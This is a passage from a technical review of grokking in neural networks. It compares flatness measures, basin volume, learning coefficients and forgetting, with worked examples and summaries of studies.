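Harwani also gives a mathematical example in which SAM cannot use the trace of the Hessian to distinguish a memorising network from a generalising one. The task, taken from Wen and colleagues, is to output the product of the first two of d numbers, each 1 or −1. Both networks have one hidden layer of rectified units and zero squared error on the training data.

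The memorising network has one hidden unit per training example. Each unit's incoming weights are r times its example's numbers, its bias is −r(d − 1), and its outgoing weight is the right answer divided by r. With d = 20 and r = 1, the unit's total on its own example is 20 − 19 = 1. Any other input differs in at least one place, so the total is at most 18 − 19 = −1, and the rectified unit outputs zero.

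The generalising network uses only C of the inputs and has one unit for each pattern they can form. With C = 2, it needs four units, each with incoming weights of 1 or −1 for the first two inputs and a bias of −1. Exactly one unit is active whatever the other 18 inputs are, and its outgoing weight gives the right answer.

In each network, one unit is active for each training example, so the squared gradient of the output is r² + (d + 1)/r² in both. The trace is the average of this quantity over examples, so it has the same value. For d = 20 and r = 1, the trace is 1 + 21 = 22.

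The squared weight norms are very different. With n training examples, they are

memorising: n × [(d + (d − 1)²)r² + 1/r²]

generalising: 2^C × [(C + (C − 1)²)r² + 1/r²].

For n = 1,000, the memorising network has a squared norm of 1,000 × 382 = 382,000, and the generalising network has one of 4 × 4 = 16. Weight decay can therefore separate the two networks, while the trace cannot. This is an example of circuit efficiency, since both networks produce the same outputs on the training data but with very different norms.

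But the trace is the wrong measure for Harwani's experiments, which used the whole training set at every step. Wen and colleagues proved that in that case SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue, and the two networks' largest eigenvalues are very different.

In the memorising network, each example affects only its own unit, so the trace of 22 is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, and every non-zero eigenvalue is 22/1,000 = 0.022. In the generalising network, each unit handles about a quarter of the examples. The gradient entries for the outgoing weight, the bias and the two relevant incoming weights are the same for all of these examples. Each of these four entries has size 1, so their combined squared length is 4. Averaging over all the examples gives an eigenvalue of about 4 × ¼ = 1. The other 18 entries vary in sign from example to example and give eigenvalues of about ¼.

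| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 1,000 | 4 |
| Squared weight norm | 382,000 | 16 |
| Hessian trace | 22 | 22 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.022 | about 1 |
| Relative flatness, output layer | 1,000 | 4 |

The memorising network is about 45 times flatter when measured by the largest eigenvalue, but the generalising network is 250 times flatter when measured by relative flatness, so which one counts as flatter depends on the measure. The example supports Harwani's claim that training for flatness can fail, and suggests that full-batch SAM would be biased towards the memorising network.

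### Which network would SAM leave first?

Harwani uses the same example to explain the speed-up. Gradient descent is stable at a minimum if the largest eigenvalue, h, is below 2 divided by the step size. For SAM, Harwani replaces h with h(1 + γh), an approximation from *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025). Here γ, which is treated as constant, is SAM's radius divided by the length of the gradient. This condition is stricter, so for some step sizes gradient descent would stay at the memorising solution while SAM would leave it.

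Harwani's proof does not check whether SAM would also leave the generalising solution. With γ = 1, the limits on the step size are as follows:

| Solution | Gradient descent unstable above | SAM unstable above |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, h = 0.022 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| Generalising, h = 1 | 2 | 1 |

A step size of 90 would make SAM leave the memorising solution, but neither method could then stay at the generalising one. Changing γ does not help, because h(1 + γh) is always larger for the larger eigenvalue, so at this scale SAM destabilises the generalising solution first.

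Weight decay would change the scale r, so we can repeat the calculation at the value of r that gives each network its smallest norm, which is about 0.23 for the memorising network and 0.76 for the generalising one. Their largest eigenvalues are then about 0.41 and 1.44, so the generalising solution is still less stable. The memorising network's eigenvalues are inversely proportional to the number of examples n, so at these scales the order reverses only below about 280 examples. Harwani's mechanism is therefore possible, but it depends on the amount of data and the scale of the weights.

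Chang and Khanna argue that SAM favours solutions in which many examples share features. Their argument relies on the noise from small batches, which is absent when every step uses the whole training set. Even with one example per step, ordinary gradient descent would not favour the generalising network in the example above. Every example's gradient has a squared length of 22 in both networks, so both become unstable at the same step size, 2/22, or about 0.09.

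Their experiments give the argument mixed support. In a small network trained on the same kind of task, the strongest SAM setting reduced the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the features from 6.2 to 5.6. But their measure of how far examples share curvature fell from 134 to 66, although the theory predicts that SAM favours solutions where this measure is high.

The link between low norm and grokking in Harwani's transformers is also less clear than in the theorem. Dividing the largest eigenvalue by its scaled version gives a rough average of the squared weight norm. For the one-layer transformer modulo 97, this is about 4,200 with SAM alone, 2,200 with weight decay and 970 with both. Modulo 113, networks trained with SAM alone never grokked and those trained with weight decay always did, but the average is about 4,400 for both. These averages come from three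 seeds and give more weight to the sharper networks, but they do not show the clean separation the theorem would suggest. Harwani limits the claim about norms to full-batch training with AdamW and SAM.

### Sharper solutions on modular addition

Two other studies report that curvature rises as networks grok. In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on modular addition. They argue that the generalising solution is too sharp for AdamW to enter at first. AdamW divides each step by a running measure of gradient size, so as the gradients fluctuate more, the steps shrink and the network can settle in a sharper region.

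For addition modulo 41, they found that the largest eigenvalue at the generalising solution was 721 times the initial stability limit. This limit assumes that the gradients are negligible, so the factor does not measure how much sharper the generalising solution is than the memorising one. They also found that adding uniform random noise to plain gradient descent did not produce grokking, which is evidence against the idea that noise alone leads networks to solutions that generalise.

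In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) reports modular arithmetic experiments in which curvature grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in directions perpendicular to the main path of training. The growth began 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Artificially boosting curvature did not make grokking happen sooner, so the growth seen before generalisation may be a useful warning sign without being a cause.

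These findings are compatible with the drop in κ that Han and colleagues saw, because κ covers only the last layer and depends on the size of that layer's weights and the network's confidence. Curvature across the whole network may rise while κ falls.

### Where the claims conflict

The two main studies agree that flatness is not sufficient, and Harwani's 180 runs with SAM alone are examples of flat networks that failed.

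They don't conflict over speed either. Han and colleagues write that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation, but this concerns a network's final performance, while Harwani measured how soon the network reached it. SAM can accelerate grokking in some networks that already grok with weight decay, although it is uncertain whether flatness is the reason.

The main conflict is over whether a network must be flat to generalise. In Harwani's one-layer runs modulo 97, the networks that grokked with SAM and weight decay scored about 29 times higher (sharper) on Han and colleagues' measure than the memorising networks trained with neither. So, at least by that measure, a network can generalise without being flatter than a memorising one. Han and colleagues could reply that a score of 784 is still flat enough, but they give no threshold, which makes the claim that flatness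 is necessary hard to test.

Confidence may explain much of the high κ in the networks that Han and colleagues rewarded for sharpness, and some of the low κ in Harwani's memorising networks, which complicates both sides of this dispute. A better test would reward sharpness in a transformer that groks on modular addition, hold the scale of its output scores fixed, and then remove the reward without changing the learning rate or weight decay. If the network generalised only after the reward was removed, the case that flatness is necessary for generalisation would be much stronger.

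## Basin volume and the learning coefficient in grokking

In Harwani's one-layer experiments, the flattest networks kept memorising. But curvature describes the loss only near one setting of the weights. Settings that generalise could still fill far more of weight space in total, either because there are more of them or because their basins extend further. Physicists who estimated the volumes found this on two arithmetic tasks. It is less certain that the difference in volume explains why networks grok.

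### Counting the settings

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, gave a one-layer transformer half of a table modulo 67. They then mapped the entropy, which is the natural logarithm of the volume of weight settings, for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. A combination with an entropy 10 higher than another has about 22,000 times as much volume.

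The method adapts Wang and Landau's random walk to a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. The weights move like particles with momentum, friction and random kicks, and the slope of the running entropy estimates pushes them towards cells with lower estimated entropy.

This push needs a gradient, which accuracy does not have, so the team replaced each right-or-wrong answer with a smooth function of the difference between the right answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers. They also kept each layer's weights within a fixed range so that the volume would be finite. The map for addition took 60 million updates, at roughly 100 GPU-hours per million.

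The transformer groks both addition and x² + y. On these tasks, the settings with the most volume at low training loss had much better test accuracy than AdamW-trained networks at the same loss. Zhang and colleagues call this gap the high-entropy advantage. The transformer never learned x³ + xy² + y, and on that task the settings with the most volume did not generalise either. Larger volume therefore goes with better generalisation only for some combinations of network and task.

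The size of the gap depends on the range of weights. In a space of 200,000 dimensions, making every weight 1% larger multiplies the volume by 1.01^200,000, which has more than 860 digits. A count over a fixed range therefore consists mostly of settings with large weights, which weight decay keeps AdamW away from. When the team instead held the weight norm at 30, AdamW followed the highest-entropy settings closely and the advantage was much smaller. But fixing the norm also removed the delay, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the original gap came from the norm.

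### Is there a barrier?

Rubin and colleagues described grokking as a first-order transition, which may involve crossing a barrier. A barrier of rare states would appear on the entropy map as a dip between memorising and generalising settings. Zhang and colleagues found no dip, and the training loss did not have to rise between the two. The test accuracy of the highest-entropy settings also changed continuously with training loss, whereas in a first-order transition it would jump.

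They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition, but their evidence does not establish this. The map reduces hundreds of thousands of weights to two numbers, so settings in neighbouring cells can be far apart in weight space, with a barrier between them that the map does not show. They also used only one prime, p = 67. Any finite system changes smoothly, so a continuous curve at one prime cannot show whether it would become a jump as p grows. Rubin and colleagues also studied different networks, and followed the features of individual hidden units instead of test accuracy. The map is still evidence against the idea that grokking is slow because generalising settings are rare.

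### Slow relaxation

Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the behaviour of glass. When a liquid cools quickly, its molecules can get stuck in a disordered arrangement before they form a crystal. The resulting glass relaxes very slowly towards a more stable state. In the analogy, training loss corresponds to energy. AdamW lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck at a memorising solution, where the gradients are too small to move it quickly towards the much larger volume of generalising solutions.

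To test this, they built an optimiser called WanD, which uses the same random walk but tracks only the training loss. On addition, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps with WanD and no weight decay, and the delay almost disappeared. The weight norm rose throughout training to about 175, nearly six times the value the team had fixed it at earlier. This is further evidence against the idea in *Omnigrok* that networks generalise only within a narrow range of norms.

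WanD is less convincing as evidence for the glass account. AdamW also needed about 2,000 steps to generalise, so WanD must have closed the gap mainly by fitting the training data later. WanD also uses the gradient of the logarithm of the loss, which is the ordinary gradient divided by the loss. At a loss of 0.001, this makes the gradient 1,000 times larger, so WanD would counteract vanishing gradients even if entropy played no part.

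WanD was also sensitive to its settings and became unstable near generalisation. In later runs, the team stabilised it by mixing in AdamW in proportions that depended on test accuracy. One of these runs generalised nearly three times as efficiently as AdamW on x² + y, but an ordinary training method could not use test accuracy to set the proportions.

### Swapping weights

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, looked for glass-like behaviour in the movement of the weights themselves. They trained the same kind of transformer on 70% of the table for x² + y modulo 67 and tracked three measures.

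| Measure | What it describes | Result with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter mobility | How far the weights move in 20 epochs | Fell from about 1 to 0.01 in the first 100 epochs, and towards 0.0001 by epoch 10,000 |
| Replica correlation | How similar copies of a network remain when each receives tiny random disturbances | Levelled off during memorisation; copies made later stayed more alike |
| Fractal dimension | How winding the path through weight space is, where 1 means straight | Fell to about 1 once the network had fitted its training data |

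Real glasses also become harder to disturb as they age, so the team emphasises the result for later copies. But a network drifting slowly and smoothly downhill would also show low mobility and a straight path. In the AdamW runs, the path became more winding only after the network had generalised, so this freer movement cannot have caused generalisation.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Physicists speed up simulations of glass by swapping the identities of particles, and Chan and colleagues similarly swapped the values of weights. Whenever a layer's path became nearly straight, they swapped random pairs of weights within it, with the number of pairs equal to 1% of the layer's weights. They undid any swap that raised the training loss above its value at the start of training. Networks with swaps generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW.

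A swap leaves the weight norm unchanged, so its immediate effect cannot come from smaller weights. But adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights sped up generalisation by a similar amount, so the speedup does not depend on swapping. Ersoy and Wiesner's account, in which noise carries a network over a barrier, would also predict it. These experiments show that disturbing the weights can shorten the delay, but they do not show whether the network was stuck behind a barrier or only moving slowly.

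An earlier proposal, *How to explain grokking* (2024), also relies on random movement, describing grokking as a random walk among zero-loss parameter settings, from narrow ravines to a wide valley. Each extra training example lowers the entropy of the starting region by a constant amount, so the region's volume shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. This would fit Power and colleagues' finding that the delay increases exponentially as the training set shrinks.

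### Does volume favour generalisation elsewhere?

The high-entropy advantage also appears outside grokking. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), Ge Zhang found it in a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. Among settings that fitted the training data, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better still. Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the measurements to other tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025). The version published in 2026 reports that high-entropy settings generally outperformed those found by stochastic gradient descent, and that the advantage was larger in narrower networks. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of width in their grokking experiments.

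An experiment by Peleg and Hein seemed to contradict these results. They drew random weights until a network fitted its training set, and these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples, because random guessing becomes too slow with more, while Yang and colleagues used much larger sets.

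Pakman and colleagues tested the range in between by counting weight settings of image classifiers whose weights are all either 1 or −1. They used three designs with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Gradient training's advantage over a typical random solution generally shrank as the training set grew, so volume seems to favour generalisation more when data are plentiful. This matters for grokking, which appears when the training set is close to the minimum size a network needs to generalise. Zhang and colleagues mapped only one training fraction, 50%, so it is unknown whether generalising settings still have more volume near that minimum.

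Total volume also differs from the size of a single basin. A million separate basins of volume 1 have more total volume than one basin of volume 1,000, but a network in the large basin tolerates bigger changes to its weights. Fan and colleagues found that their worst networks sat in the largest basins, which is therefore compatible with a high-entropy advantage. The advantage also does not show that any one generalising solution has a large basin.

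### Free energy

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes a single basin and does not require a map of the whole space. It enters a Bayesian account of which basin a network should prefer. This account gives each weight setting a probability, which is higher when the training loss is lower, and adds up the probabilities within each basin. The basin's free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of the total, so a lower free energy means a more probable basin. With n training examples,

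F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average training loss at the bottom of the basin. The second term arises because only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much to the total. Their volume is roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of this is λ log n.

Suppose a memorising basin has λ = 12, a generalising one has λ = 10, and both have zero loss. Suppose also that constant factors in the volume, which the formula leaves out, make the memorising basin a million times larger. This lowers its free energy by log 1,000,000, or 13.8.

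| Training examples | F, memorising | F, generalising | More probable basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.4 | 46.1 | memorising, by 100 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 69.1 | equal |
| 10,000 | 96.7 | 92.1 | generalising, by 100 to 1 |

If two basins have equal losses, the one with the lower λ always becomes more probable once n is large enough, whatever the constants. But a tiny difference in loss can reverse this. If the generalising basin's loss were higher by 0.001, its free energy at n = 10,000 would rise by 10, and the memorising basin would be about 220 times more probable.

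The switch in the table happens as the training set grows, but in a grokking run the training set stays the same and only the number of steps increases. Cullen and colleagues account for this difference by using λ to rank the basins and treating the time a network takes to move between them as a separate question about training.

### Coefficients for memorising and generalising

Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for λ in a two-layer network with K hidden units that squares the signals in its hidden layer and is trained on addition modulo p. Under their assumptions, λ is half the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the network's function.

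For the memorising solution, they assume that the first layer stays at its random starting values. Only the pK output weights can then change, which gives

½p(2p − 1) ≤ λ ≤ ½pK.

For the generalising solution, both layers can change. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones, and one combination of changes only rescales the unit without affecting its output. This leaves 3p − 1 ways per unit, so

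λ = ½K(3p − 1).

Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024, for which the formulas give the following values:

| Solution | λ |
|---|---|
| Memorising | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| Generalising, all 1,024 units distinct | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 343 distinct units | 27,097 |
| Generalising, 35 distinct units | 2,765 |

The generalising solution is supposed to have a lower learning coefficient than memorising solutions, but when it uses every unit, its coefficient is about three times the top of the memorising range. Cullen and colleagues describe this as a reference value and note that a trained network may use fewer distinct units. The coefficient would fall below the top of the memorising range with fewer than about 344 distinct units, and below the bottom with 35 or fewer. However, the coefficients they estimated after training rose in proportion to network width, which they take as a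 sign that wide networks are not just small ones with spare units.

The two formulas are also not directly comparable, because the memorising one holds the first layer fixed and the generalising one does not. The generalising formula overcounts on this task too. It allows 161,792 independent changes to the function, but the whole addition table has only 53³ = 148,877 output values. The formulas therefore do not show that generalising basins have lower coefficients, and the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

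### What the estimates show

Across 100 random seeds, Cullen and colleagues' estimates of λ rose to a peak during the delay and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed over this period. The estimates use only training data, so they could indicate generalisation when no test set is available. The pattern also held for other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

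The trace of the Hessian followed almost the same course as the estimated λ until the network had grokked, then began to rise while λ kept falling. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network was becoming simpler overall while its loss became steeper in the directions that still mattered. A solution can therefore become sharper, as measured by the trace, while its basin becomes larger, as measured by λ, without any change in accuracy.

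The absolute values of the estimates are unreliable. When Cullen and colleagues measured the same trained network with different sampler settings, the results varied by orders of magnitude, depending on the step size of the random walk and the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. They therefore kept these settings fixed and compared only trends. Even a trend may partly reflect changes in the scale of the weights, because the pull depends on Euclidean distance from the trained weights.

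When networks differ in design, a lower coefficient is not a reliable sign of generalisation either. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) mentions a test on sine waves in which a wide network meant to memorise had a lower estimated λ than a compact model meant to generalise.

### Complexity rises, then falls

A different measure gives a similar history. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how small a file they could compress a network into. Trained weights contain much random detail that does not affect the network's answers, so the team first simplified the weights as far as possible without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. This made the files 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler approaches.

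The compressed size rose as networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. The team saw the rise and fall at every permitted change in loss they tried.

This links the history to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument about description length. Weight decay can reduce the range of a weight, but a small weight can still store fine detail. DeMoss and colleagues therefore also added noise to the weights during training, which blurs this detail, and penalised the number of directions the weight matrices use.

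Compressed size peaked when the network had memorised its training set, while the learning coefficient measured by Cullen and colleagues peaked later, during the delay before generalisation. Neither result shows that simplification causes generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra found that effective rank also falls when networks grok, but forcing the rank to be low from the start usually delayed or prevented grokking.

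### From preference to timing

Even if the generalising basin has the lower free energy, a network may take a very long time to reach it, or never reach it. Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts the delay, using a formula modelled on the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their delays were weakly related to the change in free energy, in the predicted direction. In a second test, on a different kind of small network, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

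The weak result is not surprising, because the test used only the difference between two states, while the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between them. Two reactions with the same difference can run at very different speeds. Lakkapragada proposes measuring the barrier directly as a next step. If Zhang and colleagues are right that there is no barrier, the delay would depend instead on how fast the optimiser moves through the low-loss region.

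## Whether features in larger basins survive noise and further training

The last claim in the argument for flat basins is that features learned in them persist. Four kinds of disturbance can test this claim, and a network may withstand one but not another.

| Disturbance | What happens to the weights | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | They move a short way in random directions | Language models with noisy or rounded weights |
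| Changed inputs | They stay fixed while the inputs change | Image classifiers under attack |
| Further training | They move wherever new data push them | Networks that learn one task after another |
| Slow drift | They keep moving at constant performance | Small networks and recordings from rodent brains |

Flatness directly guarantees only that a network tolerates small amounts of noise in its weights, not that its features survive further training. Most of the experiments also measure accuracy or loss instead of inspecting the features, so they can show that the features still work but not that they have stayed the same.

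### The Grokked Illusion

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), who mapped the entropy of modular addition, ran the most direct test on a grokking task. In *The Grokked Illusion*, they compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 67. Both had a weight norm of 30 and got every unseen pair right. AdamW produced one, and the other came from a random walk designed to find the settings with the most volume at a given training loss.

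The researchers then trained each network to memorise 500 extra examples, written in new symbols so that they did not contradict the old ones. They kept the 2,244 original training pairs in the mix and stopped training once accuracy on the whole mixture passed 99.8%. The table gives approximate accuracy afterwards on the unseen pairs of the original task.

| Extra examples | AdamW network | High-volume network |
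|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | 84% | 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | 97% | 100% |

Both networks still answered all their original training pairs correctly. After training on the random examples, the AdamW network got about 560 of the 2,245 unseen pairs wrong, compared with about 110 for the high-volume network. The AdamW network had kept the answers it was still being trained on but lost part of the rule. Zhang and colleagues call this hidden fragility the "grokked illusion". Fewer training steps don't explain why the high-volume network kept its accuracy, because it took longer to memorise the extra examples.

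The weights of the two networks also looked very different. The next table covers two layers in the runs with random examples. The query weights help determine which positions the attention layer reads from. The highest possible effective rank in either layer is 128.

| | AdamW network | High-volume network |
|---|---|---|
| Query weights, effective rank before and after | 2.2 and 2.4 | 96.8 and 68.3 |
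| Query weights, angle turned | 5° | 33° |
| Hidden layer's input weights, effective rank before and after | 48.1 and 41.4 | 116.1 and 83.1 |
| Hidden layer's input weights, angle turned | 5° | 31° |

The high-volume network therefore moved further in these layers and still lost less. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it sits in a larger basin and can move far without leaving it. The pattern held in six of the nine groups of weights. In the other three, including the two layers nearest the output, the AdamW network turned further.

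### Volume, rank or something else?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high effective rank means richer features, with enough redundancy to absorb new examples, though they describe the evidence as correlational. But random matrices also have high effective ranks, about 103 for a 128 × 128 matrix of independent random numbers and about 124 for a 512 × 128 one. The high-volume network's ranks of 97 and 116 are not far below these. Its weights may contain a lot of randomness that the network doesn't use for addition, in which case turning a layer by 33° could be harmless because little depends on it.

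Mehendale and Chopra found that effective rank falls when transformers grok in the ordinary way. If the result of *The Grokked Illusion* holds more widely, the compact solutions that usually follow grokking may be easier to disturb than less compact ones with the same test accuracy. Separating the effects of rank and basin volume would require changing one while holding the other fixed, which none of these studies did.

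The comparison has other weaknesses:

- It uses one starting network of each kind. The ten random seeds vary only the later training, so they do not show how much one AdamW network differs from another.
- The training losses were unequal, at about 0.37 for the high-volume network and 0.14 for the AdamW one. A higher loss gives the original pairs a stronger pull during later training, which might have protected the rule.
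- The random walk took 120 million steps and AdamW took 120 epochs. Some of the difference could come from the length of the search.
- Fixing the weight norm removes the delay, so the AdamW network in the main comparison did not grok in the usual sense.

The experiment shows that two networks with perfect test accuracy can differ greatly in how well they keep a rule. It is weaker evidence that basin size causes the difference, because total volume is not the size of one basin, and the researchers inferred which basin was larger from the sampling method and the longer move.

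The test is also mild because the old training pairs stay in the training data. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), a model that had grokked arithmetic with one modulus was then trained on a second. It generalised quickly on the second but immediately lost most of its ability on the first. It kept that ability only with distillation, in which a network is trained to copy another network's outputs. Features from grokking can evidently speed up learning on a related task without surviving in a form that still solves the old one.

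### Curvature and forgetting

Outside grokking, researchers have studied the link between flatness and further training since at least 2020. Networks that learn tasks in sequence tend to lose the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) defines forgetting as the rise in the first task's loss after training on the second. If training on the first task ended at a minimum, a quadratic approximation of the loss gives a rise of at most about ½h‖Δ‖², where h is the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the first task's loss and Δ is the change in the weights. A flatter minimum or a smaller change in the weights lowers this bound. The approximation assumes the loss is quadratic all the way from the old weights to the new ones.

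They compared a "stable" way of training, which uses small batches, a high initial learning rate that falls after each task, and dropout (switching off random units during training), with a "plastic" one that uses none of these. On two tasks made by shuffling the pixels of MNIST digits, they measured the following:

| Training on first task | Training on second task | Forgetting of first task |
|---|---|---|
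| Stable | Stable | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 |

How the network learned the first task mattered more than how it learned the second, as expected if the shape of the first basin protects what the network learned there. The stable networks also had much smaller Hessian eigenvalues. On a sequence of 20 image tasks from CIFAR-100, stable training raised the final average accuracy from 40.4% to 59.9% and cut the average loss of accuracy from 31 points to 8.

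These experiments cannot isolate the effect of curvature on forgetting, because lowering the learning rate after each task also directly limits how far the weights move, and dropout also encourages redundant features. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques may reduce forgetting for reasons other than curvature.

Later work added correlations of the same kind. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found that pretrained networks reach flatter minima on each task, and offered this as a reason they forget less. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (2024) reported that language models with sharper loss landscapes forgot more. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), a follow-up by Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, found that networks with more units per layer forget less. It considered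 other explanations, including whether wider networks' gradients for different tasks interfere less and whether their training is lazier.

### Language models

The best test so far changes flatness during pretraining and then measures forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 20 to 150 million parameters with either AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned them on five datasets. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text. A model that learns less from fine-tuning usually forgets less, so they compared models at equal loss on the fine-tuning data.

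After pretraining on 192 billion tokens (word-pieces), a 60-million-parameter model was trained to write code. This raised its pretraining loss by 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 if with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. It also held between models with equal pretraining loss, so SAM was not simply acting as a slower AdamW.

The same models tolerated weight noise better. When the team rounded the weights to 4 bits each, a model pretrained on 24 billion tokens lost 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. Adding Gaussian noise gave a similar pattern. Two other changes that lower curvature, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final learning-rate decay, also reduced forgetting and sensitivity to noise, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse.

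Even in a flat basin, a new task may push the weights in one of the few steep directions. Watts and colleagues therefore measured curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights. This curvature was lower in the models trained with SAM, and in a separate set of AdamW runs it fell as the learning rate rose. But the quadratic formula usually overestimated forgetting, by a wide margin after long pretraining, so curvature at the starting point is only a rough guide to forgetting once the weights have moved further away.

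The method also worked on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The team trained it with SAM on another 50 billion. Compared with the standard recipe, this reduced the drop in benchmark scores by 31% and 22% after training on two mathematics datasets, by 35% after training to follow instructions, and by 40% after rounding to 4 bits. It did not reduce forgetting after training on a music dataset, and the team could not explain why.

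These results make it likely that low curvature in the relevant directions reduces forgetting in language models. They do not show that the models' features stayed the same, because the studies measured loss and benchmark scores. The results also help explain an apparent conflict over learning rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that high rates during fine-tuning were associated with worse performance on unfamiliar images, whereas Watts and colleagues found that high rates during pretraining protected the model later. Large steps can lead a network to a flat region during pretraining but can also move it too far when it trains on something new.

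Another account, from *RL's Razor* (2025), is that forgetting depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This would explain why reinforcement learning, which tends to change these probabilities less, causes less forgetting than training on worked examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variance in forgetting. This account is compatible with the flat-basin account, because a flat basin could limit the damage that a given change does while the training method determines the size of the change.

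### Delayed robustness to attacks

A network's features can also fail when its weights stay fixed and its inputs change. The hardest case is adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by repeatedly adjusting each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, within a small limit, until the network gives a wrong answer. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) generated new adversarial examples throughout training and tracked accuracy on them. They use the term "delayed robustness" for what they saw in an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary initial weights. The network began to resist the attacks after about 10,000 steps, and by step 200,000 it did almost as well on the altered images as on normal ones.

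Their explanation is based on the shape of the function the network computes. Each rectified unit switches on or off at a boundary in input space, and between these boundaries the network is linear. They measured local complexity by counting the boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of a data point. The count rose while the networks fitted their training data, then fell late in training as the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the line that separates the classes. This leaves a larger linear region around each image, so a small change to the image is less likely to alter the answer. The boundaries moved in the same way in a transformer that grokked modular addition.

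The word "always" in the title is too strong, because delayed robustness disappeared or came much later when Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard part of many image networks. They have no theory of why the boundaries move so late. The attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which can almost vanish in a very confident network, so a damaging change may exist even when the attacks fail to find one.

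This is evidence that features can become more robust long after test accuracy has levelled off. It is not evidence about flat basins, because the study tracked boundaries in input space and did not use flatness to explain the result. The theorem by Petzka and colleagues does not link flatness to this kind of robustness either, because it covers random changes to features on average, while an attacker looks for the worst change.

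*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) tested models under both further training and changed inputs. After the researchers made the models forget selected data, the grokked models kept 18.1% accuracy under strong attack, compared with 11.2% for models taken from before grokking. Both figures are low, and the grokked models had trained for longer, so the gap may not come from grokking itself.

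### Drift at constant performance

Neuroscientists have found that the cells an animal uses to represent a familiar place change over days or weeks while its behaviour stays the same, which they call representational drift. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, reproduced it in a network with one hidden layer that predicts what an agent will see next as it moves along a corridor. The loss soon levelled off, but with noise added to each update, the hidden units kept changing for far longer. Fewer and fewer of them were active, and those that remained active encoded the agent's position more precisely.

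The loss (xy)², with weights x and y, shows why noise can move a network towards flatter regions. The loss is zero all along the x-axis, which forms a valley. The curvature across this valley is 2x², so the valley is flatter nearer the origin. Suppose noise moves the weights from (3, 0) to (3, 0.1). The gradient is then (0.06, 1.8), so gradient descent mostly pushes y back towards zero but also reduces x slightly. Noise in the other direction, to (3, −0.1), has the same effect on x, so repeated noise slowly moves the weights towards the flatter part of the valley.

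Noise in the updates mainly removed small Hessian eigenvalues, which happened when units fell silent, whereas noise in the training labels reduced the sum of the eigenvalues and silenced fewer units. In recordings from four laboratories, the number or share of active place cells in mice and rats also fell with experience, while the remaining cells became more informative. These recordings match the simulations, but they do not show that a brain has a loss landscape of this kind.

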